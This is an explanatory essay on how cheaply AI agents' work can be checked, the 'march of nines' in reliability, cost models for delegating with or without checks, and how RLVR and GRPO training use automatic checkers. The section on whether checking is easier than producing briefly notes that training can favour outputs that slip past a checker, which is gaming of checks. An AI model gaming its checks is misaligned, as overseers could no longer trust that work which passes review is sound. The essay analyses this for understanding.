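# Verifiability and the march of nines: how cheap checking and high reliability decide what AI agents can take over

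## Two claims about what AI agents can take over

An AI agent is an AI model that carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as a browser, a code editor or a database. Since 2025, people predicting which work agents will automate have relied on two claims. One is that AI can take over a task to the extent that the result is easy to check. The other, known as the march of nines, is that raising an agent's reliability from 90% to 99% takes about as much work as reaching 90% did, and that raising it to 99.9% takes as much again.

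When a software company asks an agent to fix a bug in its billing program, the developers can run the company's test suite on the edited code and know within minutes whether the invoices still add up. If the same company asks an agent whether it should start selling in Brazil, it gets back twenty pages of fluent analysis that nobody can test this way. The managers can read the analysis and find it plausible, but the sales figures will take years to come in, and even a good year may be due more to the exchange rate than to the advice.

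A checker, or verifier, is anything that judges an output, such as a test suite, an answer key, a proof-checking program, another model or a person. Verifiability is how cheaply, quickly and accurately a checker can tell a right output from a wrong one. In *The Novelty Bottleneck*, a mathematical model of how much human effort AI-assisted work still needs, Liang (2026) draws the dividing line where the billing company would: code with tests and mathematics with proofs are "rapidly automatable", while strategy, design and writing resist automation "regardless of agent capability". This last claim is stronger than any in the two texts that made the idea popular.

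### Verifier's law and Karpathy's "Verifiability"

The AI researcher Jason Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, a blog post of July 2025, starts from the gap between the effort of producing a solution and the effort of checking one. A Sudoku takes a long time to solve and a moment to check. A team of engineers needs years to write the code behind a site like Instagram, and any layperson can quickly tell whether the site works. (Strictly, the layperson can tell whether the pages load. Whether the passwords are safe is another matter.)

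The gap can also vanish or reverse. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as long as adding them. It is easy to propose a diet of only bison and broccoli, but it would take years to find out whether it benefits a general population. Wei points out that people can make checking easier by doing some of the work in advance. An answer key makes it trivial to mark a competition problem, and with enough test cases nobody has to read the code line by line.

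Wei derives verifier's law from this: the ease of training an AI to solve a task is "proportional to how verifiable the task is", and AI will solve every task that is "possible to solve and easy to verify". The argument relies on reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts at a task, each attempt gets a score, and training makes whatever led to high scores more likely. When an automatic checker gives the scores, researchers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR. Wei equates being able to check solutions with being able to set up such training.

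Calling this a "law" overstates it. Wei's main evidence is that most benchmarks, the standard tests researchers use to compare models, are easy to verify, and that AI has so far solved most of them. But Wei also notes that a hard-to-verify benchmark would struggle to become popular, so there are few such tests that AI could have failed. The claim also covers only tasks that are "possible to solve", so a defender can say that any problem AI hasn't solved was never solvable. Wei also forecasts that "in the next few years" AI will solve any solvable problem that is fast to check, has an objective answer and meets a few other conditions. This forecast is easier to prove wrong because it has a time limit.

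Four months later Andrej Karpathy, who co-founded OpenAI and led Tesla's self-driving work from 2017 to 2022, set the idea in a longer history in *Verifiability* (Karpathy, 2025). He asks what a forecaster in the 1980s should have looked at to predict which jobs computers would change. His answer is specifiability, meaning whether someone could write the task down as a fixed procedure, as with typing or bookkeeping. Programmers wrote those procedures by hand, which Karpathy calls Software 1.0. In Software 2.0, people write down an objective instead, and training searches for a neural network that does well by it. Karpathy writes that "Software 1.0 easily automates what you can specify", while Software 2.0 easily automates "what you can verify".

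In the essay, Karpathy writes that an AI can "practice" a task if it can start over, make many attempts and have each one scored automatically. For other tasks, developers have to rely on imitating human work or hope that skill carries over from elsewhere, which he calls the "neural net magic of generalization". These tasks include creative and strategic work, and anything that combines real-world knowledge, context and common sense.

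So on Karpathy's account, agents will take over the advice about Brazil later than the billing fix, and nothing in the essay rules out their doing so eventually. In *Karpathy's Software 3.0 Playbook*, an account of a talk Karpathy gave in spring 2026 to an audience of the venture-capital firm Sequoia, Philipp Dubach describes verifiability as "the map of what automates next", which is a claim about the order in which tasks are automated. Wei makes an unqualified promise about checkable tasks and says much less about the rest. Only Liang describes a limit that would remain the same even if agents improved.

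A commentary from the technical publisher O'Reilly welcomes Karpathy's emphasis but argues that checking may be difficult. The software developer Tim Bray found some big errors in an AI-generated biography of himself, along with many subtle ones that nobody else would have noticed. Every one of those facts could be verified, but only by someone who could ask Bray.

### The march of nines

People who run computer infrastructure count reliability in nines. Each nine is a tenfold cut in the failure rate, so an agent that succeeds at 90% of its tasks has one nine, at 99% two, and at 99.9% three. An agent with success rate p has −log₁₀(1 − p) nines. Nielsen (2026), in *Can We Stop With the Uptime Percentages?*, compares the scale to earthquake magnitudes, since 99.9% and 99.99% look much the same on a status page, but 99.9% means ten times as many failures. Even 98.31% uptime meant 12 hours of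 trouble in a month for users of one GitHub service.

| Success rate | Nines | Failures per 10,000 tasks | Total work if every nine costs the same | Total work if each nine costs as much as all earlier ones together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1 | 1,000 | 1 | 1 |
| 99% | 2 | 100 | 2 | 2 |
| 99.9% | 3 | 10 | 3 | 4 |
| 99.99% | 4 | 1 | 4 | 8 |

The two columns on the right compare what Karpathy said with what some people heard, counting the work for the first nine as one unit. In October 2025, in *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked why self-driving cars had taken so long. "It's a march of nines", Karpathy replied, adding that "Every single nine is the same amount of work." He said a demo that works 90% of the time is "just the first nine", and that in about five years at Tesla the team went through "maybe three nines or two nines", with more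 still to go.

The phrase was older than the interview. On Tesla's earnings call for the second quarter of 2020, while Karpathy worked there, the company's chief executive Elon Musk predicted a giant improvement in its driver-assistance software and after that a long march of nines, with a massive amount of work for each order of magnitude of reliability. (Teslarati, live-blogging the call, printed "a long march of (updates)".)

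Within days of the interview, Karpathy's claim had been exaggerated. In *The March of Nines*, a post on an AI-security company's site, Zabihi (2025) says that each new nine takes "as much work as all the previous ones combined". The same post quotes Karpathy's actual sentence and ends with a different claim, that each nine demands as much effort as the last. *What it takes to build AI agents that actually work*, an essay from the investment firm Foundation Capital, describes the climb from 90% to 99.9% in self-driving as "exponentially harder" than the climb to 90%. By Karpathy's count, that climb is two nines and so takes twice the work of the first. A guest post on VentureBeat stays closer to his claim with "comparable engineering effort".

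The two versions imply very different timelines. If a company took a year to reach its first nine, it would need four years in total to reach the fourth on Karpathy's version and eight on Zabihi's. Reaching the sixth would take six years in total on Karpathy's version and 32 on Zabihi's.

Even if each nine of reliability takes the same amount of work, each one removes fewer failures than the last. In every 10,000 tasks, the first nine removes 9,000 failures, the second removes 900, and the fourth removes only 9. Gorman (2026), in *The Wall Confronting Reliable Coding Agent Autonomy*, describes the planning error that results from missing this. People who have spent N years getting to 90% assume that the remaining 10% will take another 0.1N years. If the march of nines holds, reaching 99% alone takes another N years.

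The claim originally rested on Karpathy's memory of one project, and he was not sure whether the count was two or three. Gorman cites the experience of people who have worked on high-integrity software but gives no figures. Karpathy also limited the claim's scope. He said the gap between a demo and a product is wide where failure can do serious harm, as in driving or in production code that could leak millions of Social Security numbers. It matters much less in vibe coding, where someone prompts a model for a program and accepts the result. The number of nines a job needs also depends on the volume of work. Patel estimated that a human driver makes one mistake every seven years or so, and observed that a coding agent, which produces output continuously, would get through seven years' worth of work far sooner.

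Even if each nine takes the same amount of work, it need not take the same amount of time, because a larger team or better tools will get through the work faster. In the interview, Karpathy forecast that it would take about a decade for agents to be able to do the work of an employee or intern. Within months, that already looked slow for coding. In February 2026, in a post that the programmer Simon Willison (2026) quoted, Karpathy wrote that coding agents "basically didn't work before December and basically work since". If the verifiability claim is right, we should expect such a jump in coding, where results are easy to check. The jump does little to test the march of nines, because "basically work" could describe an agent with one nine of reliability or with two.

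### Checking in training and checking in use

An agent's work can be checked during training or in use, and discussions of verifiability often conflate the two. During training, a checker scores the model's attempts, and the model keeps the resulting ability even after the checker is removed. In use, a checker inspects a finished piece of work and blocks it if it is wrong, but this does not improve the model.

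The billing company's test suite could serve both to train an agent and to check its work. An answer key is mostly useful for training, because developers have one for last year's competition problems but nobody has one for the new problem that a user brings. A senior accountant who reviews an agent's reports may be excellent at catching the errors that remain, but could never score a hundred thousand practice attempts. In a few cases the two uses merge. Wei's main example is AlphaEvolve, a Google system that searches for solutions by guess-and-check, on problems such as finding the smallest hexagon that will hold eleven unit hexagons. The score that guides the search also establishes how good the final answer is, and the skill doesn't need to carry over to other problems because only that one matters.

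Wei and Karpathy write mainly about training. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) makes the corresponding argument about use. It holds that a task is safe to automate if an agent can do it for less than a worker's wage and the cost of human verification stays under a set limit. Nobody has to specify the task fully or understand the agent's inner workings, which is why people can safely use AI to predict how proteins fold or to find proofs. The paper draws its warnings from cases where people could make something they couldn't yet adequately check: the mortgage-linked securities that banks sold before the 2008 crash, and thalidomide, which chemists could synthesise before biologists could verify its long-term effects.

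Checking in use also connects the two claims, because it can make up for lower reliability in the agent. Suppose the billing agent has two nines and makes 10,000 changes, of which 100 are wrong. If the tests catch 90 of those, ten faulty changes reach customers, the same number as from an agent with three nines and no tests. So a checker that passes one wrong output in ten (a false acceptance rate of 10%) adds one nine to the reliability that customers see, though someone still has to redo the 90 changes it stopped.

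Extra nines, in turn, reduce the need for checking. Liang gives a formula for how many steps an agent can run between human checks. If each step succeeds with probability p, and people want every unchecked stretch to come out right with probability at least R, the agent can run for k = log R / log p steps, rounded down. For R = 80%, that gives 2 steps at one nine, 22 at two, 223 at three and 2,231 at four. Liang concludes that the need for checks falls "only logarithmically with capability", but the formula implies a faster fall. Every nine makes the unchecked stretch about ten times longer, so if every nine takes the same amount of engineering work, each round of that work lets people leave an agent alone for about ten times as long.

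The formula assumes that steps fail independently and that p is known. Measuring p requires checking many outputs, which the billing company already does when it runs its tests. For the advice on Brazil, there was no automatic score to train on, and there is no test to catch a bad report before the board acts on it. There is also no record of past successes from which to estimate how many nines the agent has.

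## What makes an output cheap to check, and when delegation pays

The billing fix is easy to check and the advice on Brazil is not, but most work falls somewhere in between. Wei lists five properties that make a task suitable for training an AI:

- Objective truth: everyone agrees on what a good solution is.
- Fast to verify: checking one solution takes a few seconds.
- Scalable to verify: a checker can handle many solutions at once.
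- Low noise: the checker's verdict closely follows the real quality of the solution.
- Continuous reward: the checker can rank many solutions to one problem, not just pass or fail each of them.

Karpathy lists three conditions for practice: the task must be resettable (you can start over), efficient (you can make many attempts) and rewardable (each attempt can be scored). His list overlaps a good deal with the longer one, but only his includes resetting, and that requirement rules out a lot of work. A programmer can restore yesterday's code from a saved copy, but a salesperson can't make a first call to the same customer twice.

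Here is how four tasks score on both lists:

| Property | Sudoku | Sum of two 900-digit numbers | Code change with tests | New diet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objective truth | Yes | Yes | Mostly: tests settle what the code does, not how readable it is | Partly: people disagree about what counts as a benefit |
| Fast | Yes | By computer yes, by hand no | Seconds to minutes | Years |
| Scalable | Yes | By computer | Yes | Only by recruiting more people |
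| Low noise | Yes | Yes | Depends on what the tests cover | No |
| Continuous reward | Weak | Weak | Share of tests passed | Yes, for example blood pressure |
| Resettable | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Efficient | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Rewardable | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

Checking the 900-digit sum takes as much work as doing it, yet it scores nearly as well as the sudoku because the properties measure how little work a check takes in absolute terms. That is enough for training, but someone deciding whether to delegate a task also has to compare the work of checking it with the work of doing it. A clerk with a pencil who has to redo the sum to check it gains nothing by delegating it.

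A high score also doesn't mean that success at the task is good for anyone. Karpathy's examples of verifiable tasks include maths, code and "amount of time spent watching videos". A video platform can measure viewing time automatically and train a model to increase it, whether or not viewers are glad they watched.

### Preparing the check in advance

Kim points out in *Rethinking Verifiability* that without an answer key, checking the answer to a competition maths problem is almost as hard as finding it, because a bare final number doesn't show how anyone reached it. Kim calls the key "privileged information", meaning information that nobody knows how to produce from the problem and the proposed solution alone. Kim uses the term "auxiliary information" for material that a checker can get without outside help, such as a solver's written working, a second model's critique, or a set of tests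 that a model writes from the customer's instructions.

Auxiliary information, such as tests, saves the checker work, even though the problem and the solution already determine whether the solution is right. But it can also repeat a mistake in the solution. If a model misreads the customer's request, the tests it writes will probably contain the same misreading.

Preparing a way to check work is more worthwhile the more often it is used. Suppose the billing company spends $6,000 on a test suite. That adds $6 to the cost of each check if the suite is used for 1,000 changes, but $600 if it is used for ten, which is three times what a developer might charge to make the change by hand. A chain that opens hundreds of shops can record which sales forecasts came true and use that record to judge the next one. A company that decides once whether to enter Brazil has no later decisions to spread the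 cost over.

Sometimes preparation helps only a little. Wei notes that a list of famous players would speed up checking answers to "name a Dutch soccer player", but the checker would still have to look up an obscure name.

### Is checking easier than producing?

Fact-checking an essay can take longer than writing it, and following someone else's data-processing script can take as long as writing a new one. According to Brandolini's law, a programmers' adage, refuting nonsense takes ten times as much effort as producing it. Wei gives these as exceptions to the pattern that checking is easier than producing, which is otherwise "everywhere". John Wentworth, in the LessWrong post *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*, argues that the pattern comes from looking at a biased sample.

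People who study algorithms often get their intuition from NP, which is roughly the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check. Most believe that many of these problems are hard to solve. But this only shows, in Wentworth's words, that "among problems for which verification is easy, verification is easier than generation."

Wentworth's counterexample is a program that halts, meaning it eventually finishes running. Writing one is trivial, since a single line that prints "hello" will do, but checking is impossible in general because no procedure can correctly determine for every program whether it halts.

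Several commenters replied that nobody has to accept an arbitrary program. A customer who wants a program that halts can reject any that doesn't obviously do so, or demand a proof. One commenter compared this to ordering a pile of sand more than six inches tall. Checking a pile of 6.0000001 inches would require very precise instruments, so the customer asks for a taller pile. The programming newsletter Computer Things gives a way to check even an obscure program. The producer states how many steps it takes to halt, and the checker runs it for that many. If the number is enormous, the check is as slow as the program. Similarly, it is hard to tell whether a piece of HTML is harmless, so websites let users write in a restricted format instead.

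Checking gets harder when the producer is trying to fool the checker. An adversary looks for a program, plan or paper that will pass inspection despite its flaw, so the checker has to handle every possible input, not just typical ones. One reply in the thread argued that reviewing papers is easier than writing them only because reviewers don't have to catch every problem, and that if missing one carried a death sentence, almost nobody would feel competent to review. A response to this was that nobody would be competent to write papers under the same penalty for errors, and that delegation needs only a "meaningful probability of being caught".

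The most useful part of the exchange concerns secure software. It is very hard to show that a program has no security holes, but much easier to confirm a specific hole, because whoever finds it can demonstrate the attack. A defender of delegation therefore proposed using AI systems to find the holes. Another commenter objected that the AI would keep reporting holes and the developers would keep fixing them, without anyone ever learning that none were left.

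Both sides have a point, because they want different things from a check. It is often possible to catch most errors, but it may not be possible to rule out all of them when the producer is hiding one. This matters even if an agent doesn't intend to deceive, since training can favour whatever gets past the checker. The value of an imperfect check depends on how serious the missed errors are.

### When delegation pays

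Say a developer charges h for a job, and an agent costs a for the same job. A check of the agent's work costs v. The company pays a and v every time. The agent succeeds with probability p, and then there is nothing more to pay. If it fails, the check catches the failure with probability d, and the developer does the job from scratch for h. The rest of the failures, a share of 1 − d, get through, and each costs the company a loss of L. The expected cost of delegating with a check is therefore

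a + v + (1 − p)[d·h + (1 − d)·L]

and the company should delegate if this is below h. Without a check the expected cost is a + (1 − p)·L.

Take h = $200, a = $5, v = $20 and d = 0.9, so that the check catches nine failures in ten:

| Agent's success rate | Loss per missed error | With check | Without check | Cheapest option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | $2,000 | $63 | $205 | Agent with check |
| 99% | $2,000 | $28.80 | $25 | Agent without check |
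| 90% | $20,000 | $243 | $2,005 | Developer ($200) |
| 99% | $20,000 | $46.80 | $205 | Agent with check |
| 99.9% | $20,000 | $27.18 | $25 | Agent without check |

In the first row, the check turns a slightly bad deal into a very good one. In the second, the agent fails so rarely that checking costs more than it saves. In the third, 10% of jobs fail and the check misses a tenth of those, so one job in a hundred fails undetected and costs $20,000, which adds $200 to the average cost per job.

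The check is worth its cost when v is less than (1 − p)·d·(L − h), the chance of catching a failure times the saving from catching it. That holds until the failure rate drops to about 1.2% with a $2,000 loss, or about 0.11% with a $20,000 loss. So when the loss is ten times larger, the agent needs roughly one more nine of reliability before the company should stop checking.

Some of these results are sensitive to the rule's assumptions. The rule assumes that the developer never makes mistakes. If the developer also gets 1% of jobs wrong, at a loss of $20,000 each, doing the job by hand costs $400. Delegating with a check then costs $261, so it becomes the cheaper option in the third row. The formula also leaves out false alarms. If the check wrongly rejects one good output in ten, and the developer redoes those too, the cost in the first row rises from $63 to $81.

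In *Delegation and Verification under AI*, Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026) analyse a model with the same structure, except that the worker also chooses how much effort to put into checking. They prove that behaviour should change abruptly. The worker's expected benefit rises or falls in a straight line with the share of work delegated, so the best choice is nearly always to delegate everything or nothing. In the third row above, an agent with a 91.9% success rate would get none of the work, and one with a 92% success rate would get all of it. Tiny differences in a worker's ability to spot errors can have the same effect.

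People also adjust how long they check. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) models checking as a search in which the chance of having missed an error shrinks steadily with time. If an error takes 5 minutes on average to find and 10 to repair, and a missed error wastes 600, checking takes more time than it saves when the error rate is below 5 / (600 − 10), or about 0.85%. Above that, the best checking time grows with the logarithm of the error rate, and is about 12 minutes at one nine (a 10% error rate) and under a minute at two nines (1%).

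This has an odd consequence. For someone who follows the rule, about 0.85% of all tasks go out with an error, whether the agent has a failure rate of 10% or 1%, because they check less as the agent improves. The better agent makes the work faster but not more accurate. With a fixed d, as in the table, a better agent does both. A test suite that runs in full on every change behaves like the fixed version, while a busy human reviewer may be closer to Lijo's. (The constant rate depends on the assumed shape of the search. With other shapes it drifts.)

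Both versions also require people to know how reliable the agent is. In Lijo's example, a reviewer who overestimates an agent's reliability tenfold saves about 12 minutes of working time per task. But if the true error rate is above 8.5%, the total loss is 33.5 minutes once someone has dealt with the extra errors. Underestimating the agent's reliability tenfold wastes only about 7 minutes.

Hardly anyone knows L, so the same paper suggests working backwards to the loss at which the decision would change. If an agent saves 18 minutes per task but lets through three extra errors per hundred tasks, delegating saves time overall only if an error takes less than 600 minutes to sort out. A manager may find it easier to say whether a wrong invoice takes more than ten hours to sort out than to give an exact figure.

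### Why firms may leave work unchecked

The L that matters to a firm is the part of the loss that the firm itself pays. Christian Catalini, Xiang Hui and Jane Wu give this a central place in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, a theoretical model of an economy with AI agents. Every task in it has two costs. The cost to automate is the task's difficulty divided by the available computing power and knowledge, so doubling the computing power halves the cost. The cost to verify is

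expert's wage × time until the outcome is known ÷ expert's experience

The time until the outcome is known might be milliseconds for a compiler error and years for a venture-capital investment. Experience lowers the cost because an expert can often foresee a result without waiting for it. Comparing the cost to automate with a human wage, and the cost to verify with the budget for checking, gives four zones:

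| | Affordable to verify | Too expensive to verify |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap to automate | Safe industrial zone | Runaway risk zone |
| Expensive to automate | Human artisan zone | Pure tacit zone |

The billing fix belongs in the safe industrial zone, and the report on Brazil belongs in the runaway risk zone. Repairing a leaking pipe would be artisan work, because it is hard for an AI to do but anyone can check whether the floor stays dry.

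As computing power grows, tasks move from the bottom row to the top, but nothing comparable moves them from right to left, because checking depends on human time. The three economists expect verification to get more expensive, because junior staff become expert checkers by doing routine work that agents are taking over. In the simplest version of the model, long-run experience is proportional to the time people spend on routine work and simulated practice. Halving that time eventually halves experience and, if wages don't change, doubles the cost of verification. The experts' corrections also become training data, which makes automation even cheaper.

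The verification formula is somewhat suspect because it multiplies the wage by the waiting time, as if the expert were working until the outcome arrived. The economists defend this as the price of staying responsible for the result, even if the review itself takes little time. But it makes strategy and venture capital unverifiable almost by definition. A board can still hire an experienced person quite cheaply to spend an afternoon looking for blunders in the Brazil report, though it shouldn't expect a high d.

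The argument for why firms skip checks doesn't depend on that formula. In the earlier example, the agent had a 90% success rate and a missed error caused a $20,000 loss. Suppose customers or the public bear 98% of that loss, so a missed error costs the firm $400. The firm then pays an average of $45 per job for unchecked work, $47 for checked work and $200 for a developer, so it deploys the agent unchecked. The average cost to everyone, including the firm, is $2,005 per job. If the law made the firm pay 3% of the loss instead of 2%, checking would become worthwhile for the firm, and the total would fall to $243. This is why the economists favour strict liability and compulsory insurance.

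Huang and colleagues find the same conflict inside a firm. An employee who checks the AI's work but bears little of the loss from a missed error may sensibly delegate more and check less than the employer would like. In their model, access to AI can make an employee less valuable to the employer, even if the AI is good enough to raise the success rate and the employee knows exactly how good it is.

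### The novelty bottleneck

Before an agent can start, somebody has to tell it what they want. Liang's model of human effort treats a task as many small decisions, and the agent can guess what the person would want for most of them. The task's novelty is the share it can't guess. The person has to specify those decisions, and a longer task has more of them. The person also spends effort on checking, correcting errors and splitting the task into pieces. Liang argues that a perfect, effortless check would remove much of this other effort but leave the specifying, because someone can know that an answer is wrong without knowing the right one.

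The paper's simulations show how large the remainder could be. When 30% of decisions are novel, a weaker agent needs 0.84 units of human effort per decision, where one unit is the effort of specifying one novel decision. A stronger agent needs 0.36. Specifying accounts for 0.30 in both cases, so the stronger agent removes almost 90% of the other effort and none of the specifying. Liang chose the settings for these simulations, so the numbers illustrate the model but don't test it.

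For example, someone can tell an agent in one sentence to take $10,000 and build an app that earns $100,000 a year, and a bank statement is enough to check the result. But they may not accept an app that is legally doubtful, collapses after six months, or serves a market they can't support. They often discover these preferences, each of which adds to the specification, only when they see what the agent proposes.

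Liang's result assumes that the novel share stays constant during a task. If the agent learned the person's preferences as it worked, the share would fall, and effort could grow much more slowly than the task. Liang considers this the most likely way for the model to fail, but wrote in March 2026 that no current system learned this way. One general decision may also settle many small ones, as when a company gives the agent its style guide.

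Specifying and checking are also harder to separate than the argument implies. Elsewhere in the same paper, Liang assumes that automatic checks can cut the effort on novel decisions by up to 80%, because the agent can keep trying until something passes. This works because a test suite is itself a specification. Someone at the billing company had to decide what the invoices should contain before anyone could write a test for them, so some of the effort that automatic checks appear to save was spent earlier on specifying.

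Specifying the job adds a cost, s, to the delegation rule. In the first row of the table, delegating with a check costs $63 before s is included, compared with $200 without delegating, so delegation still pays if s is less than $137. A perfect agent that needed no check would raise that limit to $195, but specifying the job would take just as long.

The time spent specifying and checking a job limits how much AI can speed it up. Lijo expresses this limit as the time the job takes by hand, divided by the time spent specifying, waiting for the agent and checking. When OpenAI announced *GDPval* (2025), its evaluation of AI models on real work tasks, it said that frontier models could do the tasks roughly 100 times faster than experts. But the paper reports a speedup of only 1.12 to 1.39 times for GPT-5, a 2025 model, once an expert has reviewed every output and redone the failures. Lijo calculates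 that review time alone would limit the speedup to 3.6 times even if every output were perfect, so later models could approach that limit but not exceed it without faster review.

### If AI does the checking

Nearly all the pessimistic results above assume that people do the checking. Suppose instead that an AI reviewer costs $1 per job, and take the $2,000 loss again:

| Type of check | Agent at 90% | Agent at 99% |
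|---|---|---|
| None | $205 | $25 |
| Human, $20, catches 90% of failures | $63 | $28.80 |
| AI, $1, catches 90% of failures | $44 | $9.80 |
| AI, $1, catches 50% of failures | $116 | $17 |

A check's low price makes up for a low catch rate only when failures are rare. At two nines (99% reliability), the human check cost more than it saved, but an AI check is worth paying for even if it misses half of the failures. At one nine (90%), that AI check is much worse than the human one.

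Cheap AI checking would also keep the gap in *Some Simple Economics of AGI* from widening, because the cost to verify would then fall with computing power, as the cost to automate does. The economists call this an illusion, arguing that an AI checker tends to share the agent's blind spots. They model these shared blind spots as a penalty, which they assume is much greater than one. If the penalty were small, the conclusion that agents must outpace human oversight would no longer follow.

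In a small experiment by Lijo, an AI reviewer checked nine figures in short briefs that another AI had drafted, using the companies' official filings as the source of truth. When the prompt gave the drafter's true error rate, no wrong figure got through. When the prompt understated the error rate tenfold, the reviewer checked seven fewer figures per brief, and 22.5% of the briefs went out with an error. So the AI could do the checking, but how much it checked depended on the error rate given in the prompt. It also had filings to check against. No such document exists for the advice on Brazil, so an AI reviewer would have to wait for the sales figures.

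## How an automatic check trains an ability

If the billing company's developers use its test suite for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), each round of training begins with a task, such as fixing a bug in the code that adds sales tax. The model makes several attempts, which differ because a language model picks each word partly at random. A checker scores each attempt 1 if all the tests pass and 0 otherwise. The training program then adjusts the model so that the text of attempts that scored above the group's average becomes slightly more likely, and the text of those below it slightly less likely. The program repeats this for thousands of tasks.

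Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, give the formula for this comparison in a popular version called group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO. Each attempt gets an "advantage", which sets the direction and strength of the push:

advantage = (score − group mean) ÷ group standard deviation

Suppose that 2 of 8 attempts pass. The mean score is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.433. A correct attempt gets (1 − 0.25) ÷ 0.433 = +1.73, and a wrong one gets (0 − 0.25) ÷ 0.433 = −0.58. The rarer a success is, the harder the training pushes towards it:

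| Correct attempts out of 8 | Advantage of each correct attempt | Advantage of each wrong attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (none) | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | (none) |

The advantage applies to the whole attempt. If the agent spent ten pages on a wrong idea before it found the bug, training makes those ten pages more likely too. Over many attempts this should mostly even out, because the same wrong idea also turns up in attempts that fail.

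### Why the model must sometimes succeed

When all eight attempts fail, every score is 0 and so is the mean, which makes every advantage 0. (Programmers add a tiny number to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero.) Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that the model then learns nothing from the task. It also learns nothing when all eight attempts succeed. So with this method, a check is no use for training until the model can sometimes solve the task.

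If the model's success rate is p, the chance that a group of eight attempts contains both successes and failures is 1 − p⁸ − (1 − p)⁸. That is 99% when p is 50%, but only 7.7% when p is 1%, and 0.8% when p is 0.1%. The formula is symmetrical, so success rates of 99% and 99.9% also give 7.7% and 0.8%. As an agent improves from two nines to three on a task, it therefore needs about ten times as many attempts to produce each useful group, meaning one with both outcomes.

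Developers seem to avoid both ends of this range. For an early 2026 article in the newsletter of the research group Epoch AI, Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people who build training tasks or work at AI labs. Several wanted the model to solve a task at least once in 64 or 128 attempts. One said that including some tasks with a 0% success rate can help, because the model may start to solve them after practising on others. Developers might drop a task once the model passes it about 70% of the time. That is well short of one nine, so this training mainly extends what an agent can sometimes do, although practice on harder tasks may also make it more reliable on easier ones.

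### From DeepSeek-R1 to copies of Slack

OpenAI's o1 was one of the first models trained this way at large scale. DeepSeek-R1 followed in 2025 and, according to Yue and colleagues, was the first open-weight model (one that anyone can download) to match it. DeepSeek also showed that RLVR could start directly from a base model, which has learned to predict text but hasn't been trained on worked examples of the task. In a December 2025 review of the year, quoted by Willison (2025), Karpathy called RLVR the "de facto new major stage" in training language models. He wrote that the models learn on their own to break a problem into intermediate calculations and to go back when something doesn't work.

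The first tasks were mostly maths and coding problems. Barber and Denain report that by early 2026 labs were also buying tasks set in copies of real software and websites. An agent might have to make a pivot table of revenue by region in a copy of Excel, and a program then compares the table with a reference solution. Another task is to find the cheapest two-bedroom listing on a copy of Airbnb. Most tasks cost between $200 and $2,000 to write. A simple copy of a website costs about $20,000, and one interviewee put a good copy of Slack at around $300,000. One company estimates that training then uses about $2,400 of computing per task, so a cheap task with a faulty checker can waste more money than it saved.

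An automatic check can also train the final model indirectly. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on a later DeepSeek model, describes how the company first used GRPO to train separate specialists for different domains. To merge their skills into the final model, which customers use, the company had that model write its own attempts and adjusted its word choices to be more like the specialists'. For coding, the company trained the specialist with a test suite, and the final model learned by imitating the specialist.

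### AlphaEvolve: searching for one answer

In AlphaEvolve, the Google system that Wei uses as an example, a language model proposes a solution to one problem, usually as code, and an automatic evaluator scores it. The system repeatedly keeps the best proposals and has the model generate variations on them.

Wei's hexagon problem suits this method because every arrangement of the eleven small hexagons can be scored by the size of the outer hexagon it needs. A proposal that shrinks the outer hexagon by a thousandth is progress, and the next round can start from there. With a pass-or-fail score, the system would have no basis for choosing which failed proposals to build on. This is why Wei lists continuous reward among the properties that make a task trainable, even though most benchmarks lack it.

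Wei says such a search can be seen as "overfitting" to a single problem. That would be a serious fault in a model that had to solve new problems, but this search has only the one to solve. The billing company could use this kind of search to find the fastest version of its invoicing code that still passes the tests. It couldn't use it to improve its report on Brazil, because it has no number to measure the report by.

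### Does training add ability or make it more frequent?

RLVR can only reinforce attempts that the model has made, so it might only make a model do more often what it could already do occasionally, rather than teach it to solve something new. To test this, Yue and colleagues gave models many attempts at each problem and measured pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct, which is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ for a problem with success rate p. Pass@1 measures ordinary performance, while pass@256 comes closer to measuring what the model can do at all.

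They trained a model with 7 billion parameters, Qwen2.5-7B, on 2,000 competition maths problems from a set called Omni-MATH, and got these results after 450 steps:

| Problems | pass@1 before | pass@1 after | pass@256 before | pass@256 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Omni-MATH, used in training | 9.9% | 42.5% | 67.2% | 64.3% |
| Omni-MATH, not used in training | 10.2% | 28.3% | 69.1% | 63.9% |
| MATH500, a separate set | 34.5% | 76.3% | 96.2% | 95.4% |

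Training made the model far more likely to solve a problem on the first attempt, but slightly less likely to solve it within 256 attempts. To see how both can happen, suppose the base model solves each of two problems 1% of the time, and training raises one success rate to 50% and lowers the other to zero. Average pass@1 rises from 1% to 25%, but average pass@256 falls from 92% to 50%.

The pattern also held for other models and for coding and visual problems. On AIME24, a set of 30 hard competition problems, one base model solved 23 given enough attempts. Its trained version solved 19 of those 23, and no others. In a set of coding problems, the trained model solved 20, only one of which the base model had not solved.

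A model with hundreds of attempts will sometimes guess the right number, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind the correct answers to the hardest problems each model had solved. The base model had solved 25 of these in a set of school maths problems, and had produced at least one sound solution for 24 of them. A model is also much less likely to pass every test of a program by luck than to guess a number. Yue and colleagues conclude that RLVR doesn't produce fundamentally new reasoning, but that training a model to copy a stronger model's solutions can.

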